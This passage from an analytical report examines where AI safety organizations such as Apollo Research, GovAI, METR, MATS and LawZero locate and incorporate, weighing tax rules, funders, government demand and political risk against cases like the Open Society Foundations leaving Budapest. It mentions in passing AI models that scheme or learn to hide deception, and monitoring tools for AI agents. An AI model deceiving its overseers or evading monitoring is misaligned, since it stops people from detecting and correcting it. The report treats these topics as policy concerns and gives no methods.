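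American tax law affects which legal entity receives grant money. A private foundation, a charity that usually gets its money from one family or company, can make an ordinary grant to an American public charity. To fund a foreign group, it normally has to establish that the group is equivalent to an American public charity, often with written advice from a lawyer. Otherwise it has to investigate the group beforehand, sign a contract that limits how the group can use the money, and collect reports on the spending. A foundation that skips these steps can owe a tax of 20% of the grant.

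Apollo avoided most of this while it had an American fiscal sponsor, which was responsible for ensuring that the London team spent the money on charitable work. GovAI and MATS get the same advantage from their American parent organizations. Under American law, the parent must control how the money is used, so it cannot simply pass on whatever a donor earmarks for Britain, but it can do the paperwork on behalf of all its donors.

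| Recipient | Gift from an American individual | Grant from an American private foundation | Venture investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| American charity, including one with an English subsidiary | Deductible | Ordinary grant | Not possible, as it has no shares to sell |
| Project of an American fiscal sponsor | Deductible | Ordinary grant to the sponsor | Not possible without creating a company |
| English nonprofit with no American partner | Generally not deductible | Needs proof of equivalence or close supervision | Not possible if it has no shares |
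| American public benefit corporation | Not deductible | Needs close supervision | Possible |

The extra work is only a nuisance for a large foundation with lawyers on its staff. It matters more to a new organization that hopes for many small gifts, because individual donors will not pay for legal advice and do care about their tax deductions. The tax rules therefore help explain why organizations with British staff have their legal seats in the United States, but not why an organization would rent an office in San Francisco.

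### Why Apollo turned to investors

Grants did not give Apollo much financial security. In December 2024, it was still looking for long-term commitments of at least $1 million a year, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time (Apollo Research, 2024). It had added five full-time employees in six months and was expanding its work with several AI companies.

Thirteen months later, Apollo Research announced its change to a public benefit corporation, doubting that a nonprofit could keep up with demand. Its leaders expected safety for advanced AI to become a large market and wanted to help shape it, starting with tools to monitor AI coding agents. They also thought safety research was far behind what the risks required, and that a company could more easily grow to the necessary size.

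Besides 50Y, Apollo's seed investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, SAIF and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Investors offered more than Apollo was seeking. Most of this money was for the product, and Apollo Research still expected donors to pay for part of its governance work and research.

Apollo explained why it wanted to be a company but not why it should be an American one. The obvious reason is to attract investors. American venture funds know American company law, use standard contracts based on it, and often ask foreign startups to set up an American parent before investing. Britain offers tax relief to individuals who buy shares in young companies, but American funds can't benefit from it.

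Apollo's stated reasons did not include political protection either. Giving up charitable status did remove the threat of losing a tax exemption, which would help if its leaders feared the IRS. But it also made foundation grants more complicated, because a foundation now has to supervise a grant to Apollo about as closely as one to a foreign group that it had not shown to be equivalent to an American charity. Apollo's fundraising difficulties and commercial plans explain the change well enough without any fear of the IRS.

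Investors may create a different problem for an evaluator. Apollo Research wants to sell its tools first to companies that lead in building or using AI agents, and it may also test some of those companies' models. Apollo could then lose a customer as well as its access if it published a critical report. Its independent "mission director" is meant to guard against such pressure, but is one of only three directors. Transluce was stricter in its pilot, accepting computing power and equipment from OpenAI but no payment.

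### Dependence on a few American funders

A London evaluator that gets most of its money from one American donor is exposed to American politics even if it has no American employees, because pressure on a foundation affects every group it funds. If the US government imposed sanctions on the evaluator itself, every American donor would have to stop funding it. Moving staff from Berkeley to London would not reduce either risk.

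The number of funders matters as much as their nationality. Nearly all of MATS's donations come from two closely linked funders, who might stop giving for reasons unrelated to politics. An organization with ten unconnected American donors could be safer than one with a single British donor.

Savings help against any of these losses. METR took in about $5.4 million more than it spent in 2025, enough to run it for roughly eight months at that year's rate of spending. British and European public money can also help, though recipients then depend on those governments.

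Apollo's investors cannot demand their seed money back just because of bad news, so that money is safer than a grant a foundation has yet to approve. But Apollo will eventually need revenue or another round of investment. A supply-chain risk label like the one the Pentagon gave Anthropic could drive away any customer that does business with the US government, even one that bought Apollo's Watcher tool from the London office.

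## Offices opened to reach governments

Governments can attract safety organizations as well as deter them. A group that wants to influence AI policy has to explain its research to policymakers, and in the United States many of them work within a few miles of each other in Washington. The group may open an office there even if it distrusts the current administration. Distrust can also be a reason to go, because a think tank that expects bad policy will want to reach officials while they are still drafting it.

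An office opened to reach government officials increases an organization's political risk, because it exposes more staff to congressional subpoenas and FARA complaints. An organization that opens one has presumably decided that the access is worth the added risk, although its leaders may still be afraid.

### Apollo's plan for Washington

In May 2026 Apollo Research announced that it would open a Washington office in June because of "significantly increased US government interest" in its work. The office would help officials understand scheming, loss of control and the risks of AI companies using their own models internally. It would also develop policy on how these problems affect national security and government purchases of AI.

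Apollo Research had probably been planning this for some time. Its advertisement for a *US/NatSec Specialist* in Washington, which ran until late May, offered $150,000 to $240,000 to someone who would build relationships with the administration, the intelligence agencies and the military. Such officials often cannot discuss their work over an ordinary video call, so the job would be hard to do from London.

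The Senate, at least, was interested. By the end of September, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn had testified there that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, and had proposed four steps to take before models learn to hide deception. But a witness can fly in for a hearing, so the testimony alone would not have justified an office.

Apollo also has a commercial interest in Washington, since it could gain customers for Watcher if the government required its suppliers to monitor their AI agents. This interest is compatible with Apollo's stated reason for going there, because both involve talking to the government.

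### GovAI's office and the Cruz letter

On 13 November 2026, GovAI announced a permanent Washington office and said it hoped to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Senator Cruz had asked the Justice Department to investigate GovAI almost exactly two years earlier.

GovAI wrote in *Head of US Policy*, a job advertisement from the summer of 2026, that it had launched the office "last year". It also welcomed 13 fellows to a new US policy programme in autumn 2025. The office therefore opened about one year after the letter, and GovAI announced it publicly only after it had staff and programmes in place.

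GovAI's explanation is that Washington urgently needs more people who understand AI. A second group of 17 fellows took part in summer 2026. GovAI also runs a part-time course for people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks, which is easier to run in the city where they work. The promised growth has mostly not happened yet. The team had six researchers in the summer, when GovAI described the lack of a dedicated leader as the main obstacle, and five in November.

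The Cruz letter may have had nothing to do with the office. GovAI was advising American agencies by 2022, and former participants in its programmes had taken jobs at Washington think tanks. As AI became a bigger political issue, GovAI, a policy institute with American funding, would probably have opened an office there even without the letter.

Alternatively, the letter may have encouraged GovAI to become more visibly American. Cruz had accused it of being a foreign organization with an American shell, and a staffed Washington office helps rebut that. GovAI's recent research has dealt with American concerns, including obstacles to the US military's use of AI. GovAI wanted its new head of US policy to be an "honest broker" and work with people of widely varying political views. This would suit an organization seeking Republican allies, but almost any Washington think tank would want the same.

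A third possibility is that GovAI wanted to open the office earlier, but the letter led it to wait until the danger had passed. Attorney General Bondi narrowed criminal enforcement of FARA in February 2025, and GovAI opened the office later that year.

The dates fit all three explanations, so GovAI's later decisions would be better evidence. If it wanted legal protection against being accused again of being foreign, it would have reason to put more Americans on its board and make its main decisions in the United States. Its head of US policy reports to the executive director, Ben Garfinkel, and Cruz had complained that GovAI's director lived in Britain. If Washington staff take their instructions from London, the office does little to address that complaint, which could now apply to more people in Washington. Minutes from 2025 might show whether GovAI's lawyers had advised it to wait.

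GovAI moved further into the United States, the country whose politicians had attacked it, and this is true under any of these explanations, including that the letter caused the move.

According to METR's *Jasmine Dhaliwal*, a former British diplomat leads METR's work with the federal government. METR also belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency and to a California cybersecurity task force. It is unclear whether METR has anyone permanently in Washington. Both openings it listed in June 2026 were in Berkeley, but a job board's undated profile, *METR*, mentions one policy role in Washington.

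### The EU code of practice

Governments can also create work for evaluators by requiring AI companies to hire them. The European Union's AI Act has special rules for the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. The code is voluntary, but companies still have to obey the Act, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

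Companies that sign the code promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test their models, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company can skip outside testing only if it has shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it makes a reasonable effort to find evaluators and fails.

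Evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, companies give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Such access is close to the white-box access Apollo has wanted since 2023.

None of these conditions requires a European office or registration, so an evaluator in Berkeley can qualify as easily as one in Brussels. During the final drafting, the European think tank interface proposed a tighter system in its *Position Statement*. Companies would be excused only after a four-week search for a qualified assessor, and the EU's AI Office would accredit assessors. Accreditation could have given evaluators a reason to register in Europe, but the code does not require it.

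The market is also small. In Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter say they assumed its rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. Most of the companies likely to be covered are American or Chinese. If an American company keeps its most sensitive systems on site, evaluators may have to go to San Francisco to do work required by a European rule.

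### Illinois audits from 2028

Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, will require large AI companies to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and New York passed similar safety laws without this requirement, although campaigners had wanted it there too, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

The law makes each company publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the rules about that framework. Unlike an evaluator, the auditor doesn't have to test the model, but the audit covers some things an evaluation doesn't. DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors must also assess the company's "internal controls", a term the law does not define, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have enough authority.

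The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state senate passed, requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of advanced models. Neither the auditor nor the company it audits can have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring a few safety researchers, and it would have far more auditing experience than METR or Apollo. METR takes no money from AI companies, so it would have to change that policy or do the audits unpaid. Apollo has no such policy, but if it sold its monitoring tool to a company it audited, people might reasonably question its independence.

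The bill's section on audits does not require auditors to have an office in Illinois or register there. Only the AI companies must file with the state and pay a fee. The companies may require auditors to read sensitive documents on company premises, which for OpenAI and Anthropic probably means San Francisco, and may forbid them to take copies. The bill could therefore give evaluators a good reason to have staff in California but almost no reason to open an office in Chicago.

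Auditors have until 2028 to prepare. New legal demand could affect the size of evaluators more than their location. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that whether it did more evaluations for other organizations would depend partly on government mandates, whether governments preferred to do the work themselves, and whether it could hire enough people without neglecting its research.

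### Who works for the EU AI Office

The Commission also pays for evaluations directly. In May 2025 it invited bids for technical help worth €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divided the work into six lots, five for particular risks and the sixth for software to test AI agents. Contractors help the AI Office work out how a model might cause harm, build tests that only the Commission can see, and test models on request.

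The first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, went to a group led by FAR.AI, an American safety research nonprofit. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio and the French group SaferAI as partners, and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. SecureBio, also American, had previously won a similar contract from the US government (SecureBio, 2026).

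The lot on sociotechnical risks went to Technopolis Group, a European consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare the code of practice. Its collaborators include TNO, a large Dutch research organization, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit. The work began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

| Subject | Organizations known to be involved | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp | FAR.AI leads; GovAI works on threat models |
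| Loss of control | METR | Supports the AI Office's methods for assessing the risk |
| Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI | Subcontractor that attacks models to find weaknesses |
| Sociotechnical risks | Technopolis Group, TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford | Technopolis leads |

American organizations have gotten this work. FAR.AI's announcement mentions no European office or subsidiary, and METR works for the AI Office without an office outside Berkeley. The rules may still have made bidding easier for organizations with a legal seat in the EU, and a European partner such as SaferAI may have helped FAR.AI's bid.

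These contracts pay too little to move an evaluator across the Atlantic. *Your AI Safety Org Could Get EU Funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety groups to apply, valued the first lot at €1.8 million over three years. That is €600,000 a year for six organizations, or about €100,000 each if they shared it equally. A full year's €600,000 would cover one or two engineers at the salaries METR advertised in 2026.

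Access to models could eventually matter more than the money. According to the timetable in Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about models and access to them. UK AISI has no such power. An evaluator working for the AI Office might therefore see a model that the developer would not have shown voluntarily. But an American export order like the one of June 2026 could forbid the developer from providing that access, and the developer would then have to disobey either the US government or the Commission.

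### Safety groups in continental Europe

SaferAI and CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, are nonprofits in Paris. SaferAI specializes in AI governance and risk modelling, which is its role in the AI Office contract. Both groups began in France, so neither moved there from the United States or Britain. Their reasons for choosing Paris are less certain, but the simplest explanation is that their founders already lived and had colleagues there.

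Being close to the EU's institutions may have helped, since Brussels is less than an hour and a half from Paris by train. But it cannot have been essential, because FAR.AI and METR do similar work for the AI Office from America. A French group has an advantage with the French government, which has its own AI policy and a large say in the EU's.

TNO and Algorithm Audit will also help develop tests for general-purpose models. Both were working in the Netherlands before the AI Office offered contracts, so they could take on this new subject without moving.

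Continental Europe has found it harder to attract people who can test the most capable models. The chairs of the code's safety chapter warned that much of the world's talent would join places like UK AISI instead of the AI Office unless the Commission paid more and hired faster. They praised UK AISI for sending recruiters to California and recommended that the AI Office's safety unit grow to 100 staff. If the Commission follows that advice, it may hire some people who would otherwise work at SaferAI or CeSIA.

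## Organizations outside AI safety that moved for political reasons

None of the safety organizations considered so far has said it opened an office because it feared a government, but organizations in other fields have left countries for that reason. Their moves show how quickly organizations make such decisions, which parts of them move, and what stays behind.

### The Open Society Foundations leave Budapest

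The Hungarian-born investor George Soros founded the Open Society Foundations, which fund civil society groups around the world and long ran much of their international grantmaking from Budapest. On 15 May 2018 the foundations announced that they were moving these operations to Berlin. Their president, Patrick Gaspard, said they could no longer protect their staff and work in Hungary from "arbitrary government interference".

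The pressure had been growing for at least two years. The foundations said Viktor Orbán's government had spent more than €100 million of public money on a campaign against them and their partners. Pro-government media had accused individual employees by name, and unknown people had tried to secretly record the foundations' contacts. A 2017 law had already imposed reporting requirements on Hungarian groups with foreign funding. The government then proposed a package of laws it called "Stop Soros", which would have let the interior ministry ban groups working on immigration as security risks and would have taxed foreign donations to groups that supported migration at 25%, according to DW's *Soros foundation to leave Hungary* (2018).

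In April, shortly after Orbán's re-election, DW reported that the foundations were considering closing their Budapest office. They reportedly planned to open in Berlin that summer and leave Budapest by the end of August, about four months after the first public sign of the move. They announced the move the day after a minister promised an even tighter bill, and before parliament had passed the bill.

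The foundations moved an operating site where more than 100 people worked. About 60% of them were Hungarian, and several had been with the foundations for over a decade. The foundations continued their grants to Hungarian groups and promised to challenge the laws in court. The EU's Court of Justice did not rule against the 2017 law until 2020, so waiting for that ruling would have meant staying in Budapest for two more years.

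### Central European University leaves later and keeps a foothold

Central European University (CEU), which Soros also founded, said on the day of the foundations' announcement that it would stay in Budapest. But a 2017 law on foreign universities required an agreement between Hungary and the American authorities, and Orbán's government would not sign one, so in December 2018 CEU announced that it would move its American degree programmes to Vienna. Teaching began there the next year.

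CEU kept a research institute and an archive in Budapest. In 2024 it asked the Hungarian authorities to recognize its Budapest unit as a research site, and they agreed only on 28 April 2026 (Nagy, 2026, *Megkérdeztük a CEU-t, egyelőre nincs tervben, hogy az egyetem visszatérjen Budapestre*). Eleven days later Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister. Carothers (2026) judges in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?* that the new government is working hard to rebuild Hungarian democracy.

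CEU did not return quickly once its original reason for leaving had gone. In June it denied a report that it would soon teach degrees in both Budapest and Vienna. Német (2026), in *A CEU nyitott a budapesti visszatérésre, de nem költözne vissza teljesen Bécsből*, reported that by November CEU was open to some kind of return but not to a full move, partly because it did not want students commuting between the two capitals. Internal consultations were under way by 3 December, according to Molnár (2026), in *Visszatérésre készülhet a CEU, már zajlanak a belső egyeztetések*. After seven years of hiring and teaching in Vienna, CEU has reasons to stay there that are unrelated to Orbán.

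### RISC-V moves its legal seat to Switzerland

The RISC-V Foundation, a Delaware nonprofit, moved to Switzerland after its members began to worry about American trade policy. It maintained RISC-V, a free technical standard that sets out how software controls a processor. Chip designers can use the standard without paying Intel or Arm for a licence. RISC-V International's *History of RISC-V* says the group first mentioned moving in December 2018, and the new Swiss association was formed in March 2020.

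The United States had not restricted exports of RISC-V, but the foundation's members worried that it might. They had a recent example in the 2019 American controls on Huawei, which CSET notes pushed US firms out of important telecommunications standards bodies. The chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that people around the world had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" if the group were not incorporated in the US. The board unanimously approved the move to Switzerland, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*. The foundation had more than 325 members, including American and European chip suppliers and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Redmond would not say which members had asked for the move.

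In its history, RISC-V International denies that any one country, government or event was behind its decision to move, and describes the move as a way of "managing strategic risk". This is hard to reconcile with Redmond's account, in which the United States was the country that made members uncomfortable. But RISC-V International had both American and Chinese members, so it had good reason to be tactful.

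Only the legal seat moved; the companies that develop the standard stayed where they were, and the Linux Foundation, an American nonprofit, kept providing much of the administration. CSET thinks the move severely limited what the US government could do. The Commerce Department can't stop a Swiss body from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies, though it can still restrict American firms and individuals who take part. The department had already generally treated open-source technology as outside its export rules, so some of this protection existed before the move.

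The move also made some American politicians suspicious. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Senator Mark Warner (2025), a Virginia Democrat, raised concerns about RISC-V, including the relocation and the Chinese firms that held nearly half the board seats. He urged the department to consider using its deemed-export powers when American companies contribute to projects that blacklisted Chinese firms help govern. Using those powers would affect the people who stayed in the United States, whom the Swiss registration does not protect.

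RISC-V's membership has still grown, from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, according to CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership*. But RISC-V made joining easier at the same time as it moved to Switzerland, so the move may explain little of the growth.

### American nonprofits set up abroad

*US nonprofits seek refuge abroad* (Abrahams, 2025), an article on the development news site Devex, reports that the number of US nonprofits hiring Blumbergs, a Toronto law firm, to create Canadian affiliates rose tenfold over eight months. Russell-Cooke, a London law firm, reported five times as many inquiries from US nonprofits over six months. Without the starting numbers, we can't tell how many nonprofits were involved, since a tenfold rise could mean an increase from two clients to 20.

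A third lawyer, Jonathan Brinsden, also in London, had advised about a dozen American nonprofits in six weeks, compared with one inquiry in the previous three months, according to *Fearing Trump action, US nonprofits seek shelter in the UK* (Rao, 2025). Most of the nonprofits worked on international development or on environmental and social causes. All three lawyers' firms earn money from this work, and many inquiries probably lead to no further action.

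Official statistics are little help in measuring these moves. The Charity Commission for England and Wales processed 9,840 applications to register charities in the year to March 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to its report *An evolving charity sector* (2025). The report links the rise to financial hardship, conflicts abroad and social enterprises converting to charities. Even 100 American arrivals would have been only about 1% of applications, and most of the inquiries the lawyers described came after that year ended.

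Few of these nonprofits seem to have been leaving the United States. James Maloney, of the London firm Farrer & Co, told Devex that some were adding a British structure alongside their American one, while others were giving an existing British office more staff or work. The British lawyers mostly cited Britain's attractions, such as new donors, a convenient location for international work, and American professionals who wanted to live in Europe. *A guide for US nonprofits setting up in the UK*, by Garland, Rowse and colleagues, also mentions new funding. Mark Blumberg, in Toronto, emphasized politics more and described independent foreign entities that could keep operating if American regulation got worse.

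The Committee to Protect Journalists had both fundraising and political reasons for creating a British entity, which its board approved at a special meeting in April 2025. The committee had long wanted to raise more money outside the United States, but its chief executive, Jodie Ginsberg, said the new administration's actions had "certainly focused our minds". It was still setting up the entity in October.

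Funders' political fears can also affect the charities they support. On 8 October 2025 the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a British funder with $6.6 billion in assets, said it would stop funding US nonprofits because it was no longer sure how American policy would treat foreign funders, according to Devex's *US nonprofits hatch escape plans in case foreign funders dump them*. A grantee that then registered in London might do so only to remain eligible for grants, not because it feared the US government itself.

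The lawyers warned that adding a second entity can mean tax complications and another set of regulations, and an experienced American nonprofit leader told Devex that the resulting structure can be hard to undo. The leader thought it might still be worthwhile, depending on "how dangerous you think the moment is".

### How nonprofits respond without moving

In Kyrgyzstan, local and regional nonprofits stayed and worked with the American group Freedom House and with US and EU donor agencies to defeat a bill modelled on Russia's foreign-agent law, according to Heiss (2025), in *Programmatic Flexibility and Private Funding*. Kyrgyzstan passed a similar law in 2024, but by then the coalition had gained several years of work in its own country that it would have lost by leaving.

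American legal aid groups that represent immigrants have little choice about where to locate, because their clients are in the United States and an office in London would be of little use to them. These groups "barely" survived the Trump administration's attacks, according to *First Trump Came for Immigrants. Then He Came for Their Lawyers* (Paoletta, 2026). *NGOs say they’re under attack from Trump* (Abrahams, 2025) reported that other American nonprofits have gone quiet or begun to resist.

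Heiss, who studies how international nonprofits deal with authoritarian governments, thinks a nonprofit's response depends mainly on its resources. Groups with several funders, professional staff and offices elsewhere can lobby against a law or work from abroad. Poorer groups tend to hide their activities, choose safer subjects or leave. AMERA, a refugee charity, had only 20 staff and one main funder when Egypt tightened its rules in 2014. It closed its Egyptian operations and turned to fundraising and training in Morocco and Cameroon. Heiss advises nonprofits to find backup locations before a crisis, while they still have the money and time.

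Most groups in Ethiopia had no such alternative when a 2009 law barred nonprofits with foreign funding from politically sensitive work. *Who Survived?* (Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, 2015) found that most local human rights groups disappeared, and that the survivors described themselves differently or changed their work.

*Death by Law* (Fransen and Dupuy, 2024) is the broadest test of such laws, covering 96 countries between 1992 and 2018. It records 11 kinds of legal restriction on registration, funding and advocacy, and compares the restrictions in each country with the number of international nonprofits there a year later, controlling for factors such as population, education and civil war.

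More restrictions did not reduce the total number of international nonprofits, but restrictions on advocacy reduced the number of human rights organizations by about 7.7 for each one-point rise in the index of those restrictions. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one to 14. Funding restrictions had no clear effect, although Fransen and Dupuy had expected them to matter most.

The result fits Ethiopia's experience, but it is weak evidence about relocation because a group that disappears from the count may have moved, closed or rebranded as a consultancy. The totals came from a yearbook whose survey only about 35% of organizations answer. The study also measured which laws governments adopted, not how strictly they enforced them, and a law can frighten nonprofits without any enforcement.

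### Signs of a political move

| Organization | Trigger | Timing | What moved | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Society Foundations | Government campaign and "Stop Soros" bills | About four months from first reports to planned closure | Budapest staff and international operations | Grants to Hungarian groups |
| Central European University | 2017 law on foreign universities | Well over a year from the law to the announcement | Degree teaching | Research institute and archive |
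| RISC-V | Fear of future US trade rules | 15 months from first mention to Swiss registration | Legal seat | Members' engineers and American administrative support |
| Committee to Protect Journalists | Reports of planned orders against nonprofits | Approved in April 2025, unfinished in October | Nothing; it added a British entity | The American organization |

These cases suggest five signs that politics was behind a move:

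- The organization publicly blames a government, as the Open Society Foundations did. RISC-V's careful denial is a reminder that silence proves little.
- It accepts a disruption that ordinary growth would not require. The foundations uprooted an office of more than 100 people within months.
- It moves the layer that the government threatens and leaves the others alone. RISC-V's members feared American trade rules, so it changed its registration and little else.
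- It leaves reluctantly and keeps what it can. CEU first promised to stay in Budapest, and kept its research institute there after most of the university had gone.
- Its leaders treat the decision as urgent. The Committee to Protect Journalists held a special board meeting to discuss its British entity.

Some of these signs could also appear when an organization moves for other reasons. For example, a board might call a special meeting about an expensive lease. The list comes mostly from organizations that moved, so it cannot show how often others faced similar threats and stayed, as the Kyrgyz groups did.

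AI evaluators also differ from these organizations. Orbán's government had spent heavily to attack Soros and was changing the law, whereas AI safety groups have so far faced mainly letters and hostile publicity. The Open Society Foundations had a wealthy founder and could make grants from Berlin as easily as from Budapest. RISC-V publishes a standard that anyone can use, so it doesn't need any company's permission to continue.

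An evaluator needs permission, mostly from American companies, and the June 2026 export order suggests that moving abroad could make that permission harder to keep. CEU is the closest comparison because it needed a government's permission to teach. It could get that permission from Austria instead, but an evaluator could not replace OpenAI or Anthropic so easily.

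## Whether political risk explains where safety organizations are

The Open Society Foundations left Budapest because of a hostile government and said so. No AI safety organization is known to have done the same, but one might move quietly out of fear of a government, or open a second office and describe it as growth. An organization's location could also depend on where researchers live, what funders want, or how close it is to AI companies or to the officials it hopes to influence. Each explanation leads us to expect something different about when an organization moves, where it goes, which part of it moves and what reason its leaders give.

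### What each explanation predicts

If political risk causes an organization to move, the move should come soon after a threat, or shortly before one that its leaders can see coming. It should be away from the hostile government and involve the parts of the organization that the government can reach. For example, an organization that fears the IRS has a reason to change its legal seat, and one that fears visa bans has a reason to employ foreigners abroad. Leaders might openly blame the government or give a vague reason such as resilience.

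If researchers' preferences determine location, organizations should open offices where suitable people already live, when they have money to hire. Their leaders should cite talent, visas and family, and the legal seat should usually stay where it was. Funders have more effect on the legal seat and legal form, because American donors prefer American charities and investors need a company with shares to buy. Changes made for funders should come around the time of a large grant or investment.

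An evaluator that wants to be near AI companies would go to San Francisco, or perhaps London. Evaluators have had more reason to do this since 2026, when companies began to let outside testers work in their offices. An organization that wants officials to listen to it would send policy specialists to a capital city once the government there takes an interest in AI, and leave most of its researchers where they were.

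London is a poor test of whether political risk drives location, because an organization might choose it to be outside the United States or to be near researchers, AI companies and officials. Washington is a much better test, because wanting to persuade American politicians is a reason to put staff there and fearing them is a reason not to.

### Fourteen choices compared

In the table, "yes" means specific evidence supports the explanation, such as a stated reason or founders who already lived in the city. "Perhaps" means the explanation is consistent with what happened but has no such evidence. "No" means the explanation does not fit the date, the direction or the part of the organization that moved. The staff column includes family ties.

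| Date | Choice | Political risk | Staff | Funders | AI companies | Policy audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Founding choices** | | | | | | |
| 2023 | Apollo starts in London | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| 2023 | LISA opens in London | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Late 2023 | METR becomes independent and stays in Berkeley | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| June 2025 | LawZero starts in Montreal | Perhaps | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
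| **Later changes** | | | | | | |
| Spring 2024 | MATS runs a London extension | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| 2024 | UK AISI opens in San Francisco | No | Yes | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| August 2024 | GovAI creates its English company | No | Perhaps | No | No | Perhaps |
| 2025 | GovAI opens in Washington | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| January 2026 | Apollo becomes an American PBC | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No |
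| By May 2026 | Apollo opens in San Francisco | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| June 2026 | Apollo plans to open in Washington | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| By July 2026 | MATS has its own London company and office | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| 2026 | Geoffrey Irving plans a nonprofit in the Bay Area | No | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| September 2026 | LawZero announces a Berlin office and computing in Canada | Perhaps | Perhaps | Yes | No | Perhaps |

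Staff is a "yes" in eight cases, policy audience in four, funders in two and AI companies in one. Political risk is not a "yes" in any case, though it is possible in five. These scores are judgements, and another reader might change several. AI companies would score higher if Apollo had given a reason for its San Francisco office. The count for staff may be too high, because every founder already lives somewhere and "talent" is an easy reason to give for almost any office.

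Founding locations are weak evidence about political risk, since most people start an organization where they already live and have colleagues. Apollo Research chose London more than a year before Senator Cruz wrote about GovAI. In its launch announcement, Apollo answered harder questions, such as whether it might seek profit and whether its own experiments could be dangerous, but did not explain why it chose London, so the founders probably didn't think the choice needed explaining. They also put the project under an American fiscal sponsor, which suggests they weren't trying to avoid the American government.

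Later changes are a better test, because an established organization needs a reason to pay for a second location. Seven of the later changes in the table came after the Cruz letter. Four of those brought people to the United States, and Apollo's conversion to a PBC left its legal seat there. The other two were MATS's London office and LawZero's planned Berlin office. MATS kept its American charity and its Berkeley programme, and LawZero was never based in the United States.

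Political risk was perhaps a factor in GovAI's Washington office, because the Cruz letter may have pushed GovAI to become more visibly American. That would be a response to political risk, but when people say an organization has hedged, they usually mean the opposite.

### LawZero in Montreal and Berlin

LawZero is the best candidate for a safety organization that politics kept out of the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit in June 2025 to build a system he calls Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and could judge whether another AI's planned action was likely to cause harm. In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments agreed to support LawZero, and it said it would open an office in Berlin and set up dedicated computing in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing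 from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026). LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" C$300 million.

Political risk isn't needed to explain why LawZero is in Montreal. Bengio had founded Mila, the city's AI research institute, and LawZero grew out of it. About 40 staff were working in Mila's building in July (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Early funders didn't draw LawZero to Canada either, since the ones it listed were mostly American, including Open Philanthropy and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

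Politics mattered more to LawZero's expansion. In February 2026, Canada and Germany formed an alliance to "reduce strategic technology dependencies" and named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would help build AI "on Canadian terms". He had earlier argued that Canada needs its own infrastructure for such research, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*.

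Bengio agrees with much of this. In an interview for RBC's *AI's Power, Pitfalls and Potential*, he said Canada's AI industry should be able to grow "without selling out", and that the country would otherwise lose its autonomy. He had recently visited at least a dozen governments and hoped several of them would jointly build AI as a public good. He doubted Canada could replace foreign chips, but thought it could compete in algorithms because of its researchers.

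This comes closest to showing that politics has decided where a safety organization puts any of its resources. But Solomon and Bengio worry about a country's dependence on American and Chinese technology, and neither has said that Washington might punish LawZero. The two governments that supported LawZero also had an ordinary reason to want their money spent at home, as governments do when they fund battery factories. Without their support, LawZero might have bought computing wherever it was cheapest.

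LawZero has said that it is a nonprofit partly so that it is "insulated from market and government pressures". This political reason explains its legal form but not its location, since it would apply equally to a nonprofit in Boston. The Canadian and German funding may make LawZero less independent of government, because it could be several times the US$30 million that LawZero reportedly raised from its first donors. An organization that plans to use that funding to grow from 40 people to well over 300 would find it hard to defy either government.

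LawZero can stay out of the United States much more easily than evaluators such as METR and Apollo could. Bengio told RBC that his team can do its current research by training small models and adapting "open-weight" ones, which anyone can download. METR and Apollo need permission to study models that American companies have not yet released.

### MIRI's search for a new home

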